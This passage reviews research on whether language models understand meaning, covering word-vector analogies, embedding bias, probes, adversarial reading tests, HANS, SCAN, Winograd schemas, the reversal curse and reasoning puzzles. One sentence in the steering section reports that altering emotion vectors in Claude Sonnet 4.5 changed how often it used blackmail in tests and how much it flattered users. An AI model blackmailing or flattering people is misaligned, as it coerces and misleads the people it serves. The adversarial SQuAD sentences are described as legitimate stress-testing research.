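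The largest models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, Scale Labs' test of intuitive reasoning about pictures and videos, the same model scores 53.6% and Gemini 4 Argon leads with 55.4%. The two tests have no common scale, and without a human score on the visual test, it is unclear whether 55% is poor or respectable.

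Models now match people on some visual tasks. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives an AI agent about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and asks for a floor plan, which means working out how the rooms connect. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect plans score 1, Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586.

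## Experiments on word vectors, and word vectors as a baseline for deep models

A network could score well on ImageNet without using information about how the parts of a picture fit together. Word2vec's analogy scores are open to a similar objection, because they came partly from a rule that excludes the question's own words from the answer.

### The analogy test under scrutiny

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Let the vector for "king" be (4, 2, 0), "queen" (4, 0, 2), "man" (0, 1, 3) and "woman" (0, 0, 3). Then

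$$v_{\text{king}}-v_{\text{man}}+v_{\text{woman}}=(4,\,1,\,0)$$

The program looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with this result. The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths, and it equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. Here it is 0.98 for "king" and 0.87 for "queen", so the program returns "queen" only if it excludes the words in the question. With that exclusion, it would return "queen" even without the arithmetic, because "queen" is the closest other word to "king" (0.80). Huber (2019) describes the same ranking, "king" first and "queen" second, in real word2vec vectors.

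Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran word2vec's original test with the question's own words allowed as answers. In terms of the example "king − man + woman", the top answer was the word in the position of "king" 93% of the time and the word in the position of "woman" 5% of the time, so at most 2% of answers were right. Linzen then excluded the question's words again and compared the arithmetic with simpler methods. The full arithmetic got 60% right on average across 14 types of question, while taking the nearest neighbour of "king" and ignoring the other two words got 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone got 70%, and even moving in the opposite direction got 45%. The arithmetic therefore helps, but much less than the headline scores suggest.

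Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found a smaller but still large effect with Google's published vectors, whose accuracy fell from 74% to 21% when the question words were allowed as answers. Linzen notes that a person would rule out those words too. Excluding them is a sensible way to solve analogies, but it makes a high score weak evidence that the vectors form parallelograms.

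The exclusion is necessary whenever the two sides of the parallelogram are not parallel enough. Write $o_a$ for the step from "man" to "woman" and $o_b$ for the step from "king" to "queen". Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derived a condition that, for "king" and "queen" vectors of equal length, amounts to saying that "queen" beats "king" only if

$$o_a\cdot o_b>\tfrac12\lVert o_b\rVert^2$$

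In the invented example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. If the two steps are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. Real steps for the same relation tend to point in a similar direction, but the angle between them is usually larger than that.

Analogy results also vary with the example pair. In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten other verb pairs with the same relation. Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer, while the other nine pairs gave words such as "marries", "eloped" and "fiancée".

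The vectors can still contain the relations despite these results. Fournier and colleagues compared how parallel the steps are between true pairs, such as France to Paris, and between shuffled pairs, such as France to Beijing. The true steps were more parallel in word2vec and in several other sets of vectors, which would not happen if the vectors only kept countries in one region and capitals in another. Rogers and colleagues also tested a method that learns from many examples what female words have in common and then looks for the female word closest to "king". It was far more accurate than the arithmetic, and it worked about equally well when the question words were allowed as answers.

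### Which relations the vectors capture

More than half of the semantic questions in the original test are about capital cities. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader set of 99,200 questions divided equally among 40 relations. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the original test scored 28.5% on this one. The table shows some results for vectors that Gladkova and colleagues calculated directly from word counts. These vectors scored high and low on the same relations as GloVe.

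| Relation | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Athens : Greece | 77 |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71 |
| Opposite | up : down | 33 |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25 |
| Colour | blood : red | 18 |
| Synonym | sofa : couch | 16 |
| Animal sound | dog : bark | 3 |
| Person who does something | provide : provider | 2 |
| Animal shelter | fox : den | 0 |

Plurals are easy partly because "student" and "students" occur in nearly the same contexts and so lie close together, while "provide" and "provider" are different parts of speech and lie further apart. Rogers and colleagues confirmed that accuracy falls as the distance between a word and its partner grows. Some of the low scores are unfair because the exclusion rule bars the only right answer. If the question is "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the answer is "white", but the rule excludes it because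 it already appears in the question.

### Related words and opposites

A vector's neighbours can be words that mean the same thing or words that often appear together. Older tests of word similarity did not separate the two. WordSim-353, a widely used set of human ratings, gives "clothes" and "closet" 8 out of 10, although a closet is not a kind of clothing. In 2014 Felix Hill, Roi Reichart and Anna Korhonen published SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs whose raters were told to judge similarity and ignore association. They gave "clothes" and "closet" 1.96. Word2vec's ranking of pairs correlated at about 0.66 with WordSim-353 but only 0.41 with SimLex-999.

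Antonyms are a worse problem, because "cheap" and "expensive" fit into almost all the same sentences. A model that learns a word from the words around it therefore puts them close together. In the table above, the vectors found "down" from "up" twice as often as they found "couch" from "sofa". Confusing "cheap" with "expensive" is a serious mistake for a system that recommends restaurants. In 2016 Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues used hand-made lists of synonyms and antonyms to adjust finished vectors, moving synonyms together and antonyms apart. Applied to vectors that other researchers had already tuned on paraphrases, this method raised the best correlation with SimLex-999 to 0.74.

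### Several senses in one vector

In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the static embedding of a word with several senses is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had. For "spring", which can mean a season, a coil or a source of water, that gives

$$v_{\text{spring}}\approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{season}}+\alpha_2 v_{\text{coil}}+\alpha_3 v_{\text{water}}$$

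They could often recover the senses from the sum, but a static vector cannot indicate which sense a particular sentence uses. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a related example, the reply "Not too bad actually", in which the fixed vector for "bad" suggests the opposite of what the speaker means.

In the Word-in-Context test, which Mohammad Taher Pilehvar and Jose Camacho-Collados introduced in 2018, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A static embedding gives the word the same vector in both, so on its own it can do no better than chance, which is 50%. BERT scored about 65% in the original experiments, and by 2022 the best models scored about 78%, close to the human score of 80%.

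Transformers still start with a fixed vector for each token, something like a dictionary. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the input vectors of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, into 200 clusters. They discarded 74 that contained mostly symbols and fragments of words. Of the rest, 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, such as words for clothing, smells or family members. The researchers judged this themselves, but the result shows that the layers above start from vectors much like word2vec's.

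Those layers do more than make a standard adjustment to each word. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave 23 language models about 1,000 words, each in a neutral prompt and in prompts that mentioned, for example, a typical situation or the word's sensory properties. They recorded how far and in what direction each word's vector moved. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in these movements, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. Static vectors have an advantage for measurement, such as tracking how attitudes in newspapers changed. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) points out that contextual vectors mix meaning with punctuation, capital letters and position, which makes distances between them harder to interpret.

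### Properties that people seldom write down

Writers often leave out what readers already know, and this affects word vectors too. In 2017 Li Lucy and Jon Gauthier tested whether the vectors encode the properties people list when asked to describe everyday objects. Standard vectors failed to encode many of the perceptual properties, such as colour and shape.

Deeper models pick up the same problem from text. In 2021, Cory Paik and colleagues collected human judgements of the colours of 521 objects and compared them with language models' answers. The answers were closer to how often the colours appeared in text than to the human judgements. Models also trained on images did better, so the problem here comes mainly from the data.

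Static vectors do pick up some physical knowledge indirectly. In 2022 Gabriel Grand and colleagues drew a line from words such as "small" to words such as "large" and measured how far along it each animal's vector fell. The order of the animals agreed fairly well with people's ratings of size, and similar lines worked for danger and temperature. A mouse and an elephant fall at different points on the size line even though few texts compare them directly.

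### Social bias

Vectors that learn from what people write also learn their prejudices. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted a psychological test, which measures how quickly people pair words, into a test of vectors. It takes two sets of attribute words, such as $A$ for careers and $B$ for family, and scores a word $w$ by

$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

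A positive score means that the word lies closer to the career words. The test then compares two sets of target words, such as male names $X$ and female names $Y$:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X\cup Y}$$

The largest possible value for two sets of equal size is 2. GloVe vectors trained on web text scored 1.50 for finding flowers more pleasant than insects, a harmless association. They scored 1.81 for linking men with careers and women with family, and 1.41 for finding European-American names more pleasant than African-American ones. Some of these associations describe the world accurately. Across 50 occupations, how strongly a job's vector was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States. A system that screens job applicants could do harm with such associations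 whether or not they are accurate.

Analogies made bias in word vectors widely known, but they measure it poorly. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), generated pairs of words that differ as "he" and "she" do and asked ten people to judge each pair. Twenty-nine of the 150 pairs struck at least half of the judges as stereotypes. Nissim and colleagues object that some of the best-known examples are misleading because of the exclusion rule, which prevents the program from answering with a word from the query. The unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is "doctor", which the rule excludes. The answer was "gynecologist" with the rule and "doctor" without it. Lifting the rule also changed the answer to the title's analogy from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

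They found worse problems in how researchers chose what to report. Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran a query about race backwards and still found an answer that seemed to confirm the stereotype. In a later version of their paper, one of the words they reported as an answer ranked 7,172nd on average.

Nissim and colleagues don't dispute that the vectors are biased, and the association test doesn't depend on any exclusion rule. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined vectors from which Bolukbasi's method had removed the direction separating "he" from "she". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias before the correction and sorted their corrected vectors into two clusters. The clusters still matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. The analogies exaggerated some examples of bias, but they also encouraged the idea that bias lay along one direction and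 was easy to remove.

### What a probe can show

A static vector is simple enough to test by looking at its neighbours. The internal vectors of a large transformer have thousands of numbers and change with every sentence, so researchers often use probes instead. Suppose the question is whether a language model's vectors contain the latitude of a city. Researchers feed in the names of thousands of cities and record the vector $h_i$ that one layer computes for each. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

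$$\sum_i\left(y_i-w\cdot h_i-b\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the true latitude. The second term, with its strength $\lambda$, keeps the weights small so that the probe doesn't simply memorise the training cities. The language model itself does not change. The test is how well the probe predicts cities it has not seen, usually measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in latitude that its predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

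A high score shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector is enough to estimate latitude, but not that the model ever uses that estimate. In 2020 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors and checked how much its word predictions suffered. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it. A probe can also do some of the learning itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word a random label and found that probes could learn many of these labels, especially if the probes had hidden layers.

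Success in one context may not carry over to another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an approximate error rate for a probe that learns a distinction in one setting and meets it in a second:

$$\text{error}\approx\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\lVert u\rVert$ is the distance between the two classes in the new setting, $\sigma$ is the spread of the examples along the probe's direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $\alpha$ is the cosine between the directions that separate the classes in the first and second settings. For a probe that is trained to detect gender on "man" and "woman" and then tested on "king" and "queen", $\alpha$ measures how close the four word vectors come to forming a parallelogram. If $\lVert u\rVert/2\sigma$ is 2, the error is 2% when the directions are parallel,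 16% when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 50% when they are perpendicular.

### Word vectors as a baseline

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and could predict where places are and when historical figures died. They took this as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics and had the basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static embeddings, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors, with no layers and no context. On the full test data, these averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for location, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2, and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.79 to 0.84.

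Averaged word vectors can't distinguish between two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used static vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles. The table compares them on the places and people that have such vectors. Pythia is an older open language model.

| | Latitude, longitude ($R^2$) | Median error (km) | Year of death ($R^2$) | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
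| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

In the word vectors, the names of eastern places lay closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places lay closer to the names of American universities. Clues like these are good for identifying a place's country. Guessing that every place lies at the average position of its country would already give an $R^2$ of about 0.96, so a high score needs little knowledge of where places lie within a country. None of the probes worked well on a continent missing from their training data.

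Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century, which somewhat understates that advantage. The article vectors match Pythia on $R^2$, but their typical error in kilometres is twice as large. They also start with the correct identity of each place, which a language model has to infer from the name. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's vectors everything that predicted the country, a new probe could still partly order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing the information shared with static vectors lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2, a small model from 2023, evidently contains some finer geography that GloVe lacks.

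The other two cases concern feelings. In 2026 Valen Tagliabue and colleagues found a direction in 25 language models that separated sentences about pain, such as one about a knife slicing a finger, from control sentences about fear, sadness or nothing unpleasant. A pain sentence scored higher than a control 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for averaged word vectors. The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences (66% to 71%), which the language models could do.

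Researchers at Anthropic had found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that never named the emotion. Barenholtz used static word vectors to pick the emotion in similar stories, written by another model, from a list of twelve. The picks were right 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still mention arrest, unemployment and divorce, and those words are enough to identify the emotion.

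Decoding alone therefore cannot show whether a model has built a map or only learned which words go with which places. Nor is it evidence of feelings. Barenholtz argues only that these scores don't establish that language models have world models, not that they lack them.

### Changing the internal state

Better evidence comes from altering the information a probe finds in a model and checking whether the model's output changes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal. A probe with a hidden layer could read the state of each square from the model's internal vectors with an error of under 2%.

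Li and colleagues then changed the vectors until the probe's output was a different board, for example with one disc flipped from black to white. The model's predictions switched to the moves that were legal on the altered board, which should not have happened if it had only memorised common sequences. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed), compared with 2.68 when the vectors were left unchanged. The method also worked on boards that cannot arise in a real game. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple linear probes also work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. They could then flip a disc just by adding a vector in the right direction.

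This is strong evidence of an internal model that affects behaviour, but Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules. In full-sized language models the effects are less clear-cut. The studies of pain and emotion that Barenholtz re-examined also altered the models' behaviour by changing their internal vectors. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the emotion vectors altered how often the model used blackmail in tests and how much it flattered users. Static vectors cannot account for such results because they don't produce behaviour.

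Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state, often works on average but fails in individual cases. Braun tested this on 36 behaviours in a version of Llama-2. For some behaviours, steering had no effect or the opposite effect on many inputs. It worked best when the differences between positive and negative training examples all pointed in roughly the same direction, which suggests that a single direction is too simple to describe many behaviours.

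An internal model can also be good enough for familiar problems but wrong elsewhere. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always chose legal turns and found valid routes. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from these choices contained streets that could not physically exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut the models' accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Models trained on random routes instead of real journeys formed a more accurate map, so the transformer's design did not make the distortion inevitable.

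## Experiments on whether language models understand what they read

Researchers could compare Othello-GPT's internal board with the real one, but they have no equivalent reference for the meaning of a paragraph, so most experiments on understanding test behaviour. A researcher gives a model a text, asks what follows from it, and then changes the text in a way that a competent reader would handle easily. Such tests from 2017 to 2019 supplied much of the evidence for Marcus's claim. They used networks far smaller than today's, and some of the failures turned out to depend on the training data or the test itself.

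### A misleading sentence in the passage

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and every answer is a phrase in the paragraph. Systems earn partial credit through the F1 score. It combines precision $P$, the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall $R$, the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave:

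$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and a system returns "quarterback John Elway", then precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.8. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that reading comprehension systems were mostly matching keywords. To test this, they wrote a program that ends the passage with an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program replaces "ABC" with "NBC", a close neighbour among GloVe's word vectors, and "domestic" with its opposite, "foreign". It then inserts a made-up answer, "Central Park", to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar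 and threw out any sentence that changed the right answer.

One passage said that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading system answered correctly. After the program added a sentence saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean".

The average score across sixteen systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, and people's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. Both drops are exaggerated, because the program could try up to five versions of the sentence and keep whichever produced the worst answer. With one version picked at random, people scored 89.2% and the systems averaged about 47%. In this fairer comparison, people lost 3 points and the systems lost 29.

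Adversarial images exploit networks' sensitivity to changes that do not matter. Jia and Liang point out that the systems they tested had the opposite fault, because they missed important differences between the added sentence and the question. Depth did not cause this fault, since the one simple linear classifier among the sixteen systems fell from 50.4% to 23.2%, lower than any of the deep networks.

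### Clues in the training data

Another common test, natural language inference, asks about two sentences directly. Given a premise, the model must decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true, might be true or is definitely false. The usual labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions for one large dataset, SNLI, gave these examples:

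| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

Paid workers wrote the hypotheses, and they tended to use certain words for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later and more varied dataset, it labelled about 53% correctly. Hypotheses containing words such as "nobody" and "no" were more likely to be contradictions, those that added a purpose were more likely to be neutral, and those with general words such as "animal" were more likely to be entailments. Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably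 because many premises described pictures of dogs.

Other datasets had the same problem. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports a similar check on ten datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), the classifier did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses also reveal their labels when language models write them instead of workers.

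To see how much the leading systems relied on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best system scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that systems "rely heavily" on the clues. The clues had inflated the best system's score, but its score on the second group, where they pointed to the wrong label, was still about twice what guessing would give, so it must also have been comparing the two sentences.

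A system that compares the two sentences can still do so badly. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although both premises contain every word of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. They found 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data in which this shortcut gave the right answer and only 261 in which it did not, so training did little to discourage it.

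The HANS test set contains 30,000 pairs of sentences, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of them. Besides word overlap, it tests two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a premise implies any unbroken run of words within it, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply that the actor danced. The other is to assume that a premise implies any complete clause within it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept.

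Four systems that did well on MultiNLI were given a separate test, and they answered "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, for almost every pair. On pairs where that answer was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT did best overall, but it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

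Marcus described this kind of failure with "John promised Mary to leave". One of the four systems ignored word order and could not have passed. Earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had the necessary information. McCoy and colleagues also found that adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors. BERT had therefore failed to learn something its design could represent, mainly because its training examples rarely required it.

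### New combinations of familiar words

To find out whether a phrase is new to a large language model, researchers have to search its training data. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, avoided this problem by inventing a small language, SCAN, and training networks only on it. SCAN has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, and the network must translate each command into a series of actions.

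Take "jump opposite left after walk around left". "Around left" means turning left and doing the action, four times over. "Opposite left" means turning left twice and then doing the action once. "After" puts the second half of the command first. The correct output is therefore

$$\underbrace{\text{LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK}}_{\text{walk around left}}\;\underbrace{\text{LTURN LTURN JUMP}}_{\text{jump opposite left}}$$

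Lake and Baroni tested 180 recurrent network designs on commands such as "walk twice". When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. One network reached about 93% accuracy after training on 4% of the commands. They then trained networks on every command for walking, running and looking, but on "jump" only by itself. A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

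The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. The score was higher because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce it as part of a longer sequence. They had produced JUMP only in answer to the single word "jump". This fits Marcus's argument that what a network learns about producing one word does not automatically carry over to another. But adding 8 longer "jump" commands to the training data raised the score on the remaining "jump" commands to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

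The networks also struggled with longer sequences. After training on sequences of up to 22 actions, they got at most 20.8% of longer ones right, or 60.2% when given the correct length of the answer.

These results are for recurrent networks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks later generalised better on SCAN, although their errors followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that a good score on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation.

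Six years later, Lake and Baroni, who had built SCAN, largely solved the "jump" problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They used an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million parameters, tiny by current standards. When training it on SCAN, they kept changing what the words meant, so the network had to work out each word's meaning from the examples it was given. Its error rate on new "jump" commands was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same architecture trained in the usual way, so the architecture had not prevented it from generalising.

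They also compared the approach with people, using invented languages of coloured discs. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and answered 10 new questions. They got 80.7% right and the network got 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. These figures are close partly by design, because the training data included people's typical mistakes at about the rate people made them. When the best of ten trained networks gave its most probable answer to each question, it made no mistakes.

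The approach did not solve the problem of length. Its error rate was 100% on SCAN's longer sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test. Goodale and Mascarenhas, whose other retests found failures on many random queries, also trained networks on rules that repeat a disc fewer or more than four times, but never exactly four. The networks could not reliably apply a rule that repeats it four times. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also lists examples that the 2023 network got wrong. By contrast, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that networks trained on many related tasks could handle new pairings of colours and animals. Like people, they did better when related examples were grouped together rather than mixed with others.

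Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method works on new problems that resemble those in training, even if the words and combinations are new, but does not extend to entirely new kinds of problems. Large language models train on a far wider range of problems, so fewer should be new to them. GPT-4 still scored only 58% on the disc task in 2023, but it is several generations old.

### The Winograd schemas

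Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, wanted a test that no simple clue could solve. In 2010 he proposed pairs of sentences such as this one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The system has to identify what "it" refers to. Changing one word changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right half the time. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word associations could solve, such as one about a racing car passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

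At a 2016 competition on Winograd schemas, no system did much better than chance. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reviews these results and concludes that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense, let alone for intelligence. Marcus was a co-author, and Vid Kocijan had built the first system to do much better than chance.

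Some researchers objected to the test long before any program passed it, although the original argument was that any score reliably above 50% would be a significant step towards understanding. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who was building the collection, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn little about language. Kocijan and colleagues also found the test harder to construct than they had expected. It is hard to show that word associations cannot solve a sentence unless one specifies which texts the associations come from, and a language model is trained on far more text than the test's writers could check.

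The result still matters because trained networks chose between the trophy and the suitcase without any hand-written knowledge about size and containers. In 2011 it seemed reasonable to suppose that a system would need to reason from knowledge about these things to make that choice. The schemas cannot show whether the networks could use the same knowledge elsewhere, for example to pack a suitcase.

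### Facts learned in one direction

Later experiments tested large language models. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each reworded 30 times. The model answered correctly 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the piece, but only 0.1% of the time when asked what Hawthorne was known for. When the training facts began with the name, the model could not give the name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models and more training examples made no difference.

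The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Gradient descent may explain the reversal curse. A model that reads "A is B" from left to right is trained to predict B after A, but never A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than a wrong one. Marcus's network for copying even numbers failed on the last digit for much the same reason.

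Training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence, as BERT's does, can remove a model's failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B". Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that these methods work only if training makes the model predict A as well as B. The models then seem to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact they can use both ways.

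A model that reversed every statement it read would also make mistakes, because "Every poodle is a dog" does not imply that every dog is a poodle. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), a fair test must ask only for reversals that follow from the original statement.

Berglund and colleagues found that the reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-4 could easily infer that B is A from a prompt stating "A is B". The reversal curse therefore limits what models can recall from training, not what they can infer from a text they are given. It matters most for obscure facts, because well-known ones usually appear in the training texts in both orders.

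### Irrelevant facts in a word problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, applies Jia and Liang's idea to school mathematics. It turns word problems into templates, so that researchers can change the names and numbers without changing the method of solution. A second set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Suppose a shop sells 12 lamps on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and four of Tuesday's lamps are blue. The shop has sold 27 lamps, but a model that uses every number in its calculation may subtract the four.

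Accuracy dropped sharply on GSM-NoOp, and newer models lost more than older ones. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, did not restore its score. The researchers concluded that models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding what they mean.

An extra clause also makes a problem longer, and length alone might cause mistakes. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests this possibility with a rebuilt GSM-NoOp and two kinds of filler. Filler without digits had no measurable effect, so the added length was not the cause. Filler containing a number lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points when models wrote out their reasoning and 7 when they did not. Clauses containing a number that seemed relevant to the problem lowered it by roughly 10 points in both cases.

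The ten-point drop is much smaller than the drop for the systems Jia and Liang tested, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Writing out the reasoning did not eliminate the drop. People may be vulnerable too, because schoolchildren learn that a teacher who mentions a number usually expects them to use it. Without human scores on the same altered problems, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is specific to language models.

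### Puzzles with thousands of moves

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, were supposed to fix such weaknesses. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another study from Apple, tested them on puzzles that can be made as large as needed. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

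The reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles. On the easiest ones, ordinary language models often did better than the reasoning models. The Apple researchers took the failure on larger puzzles as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Critics answered that the test did not measure what it was meant to. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves, and a model can run out of room before listing them all. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several leading models were asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote it correctly. However, the program is in many textbooks, so a model could have written it from memory. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the Apple study also marked models on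 versions of River Crossing that have no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain rules.

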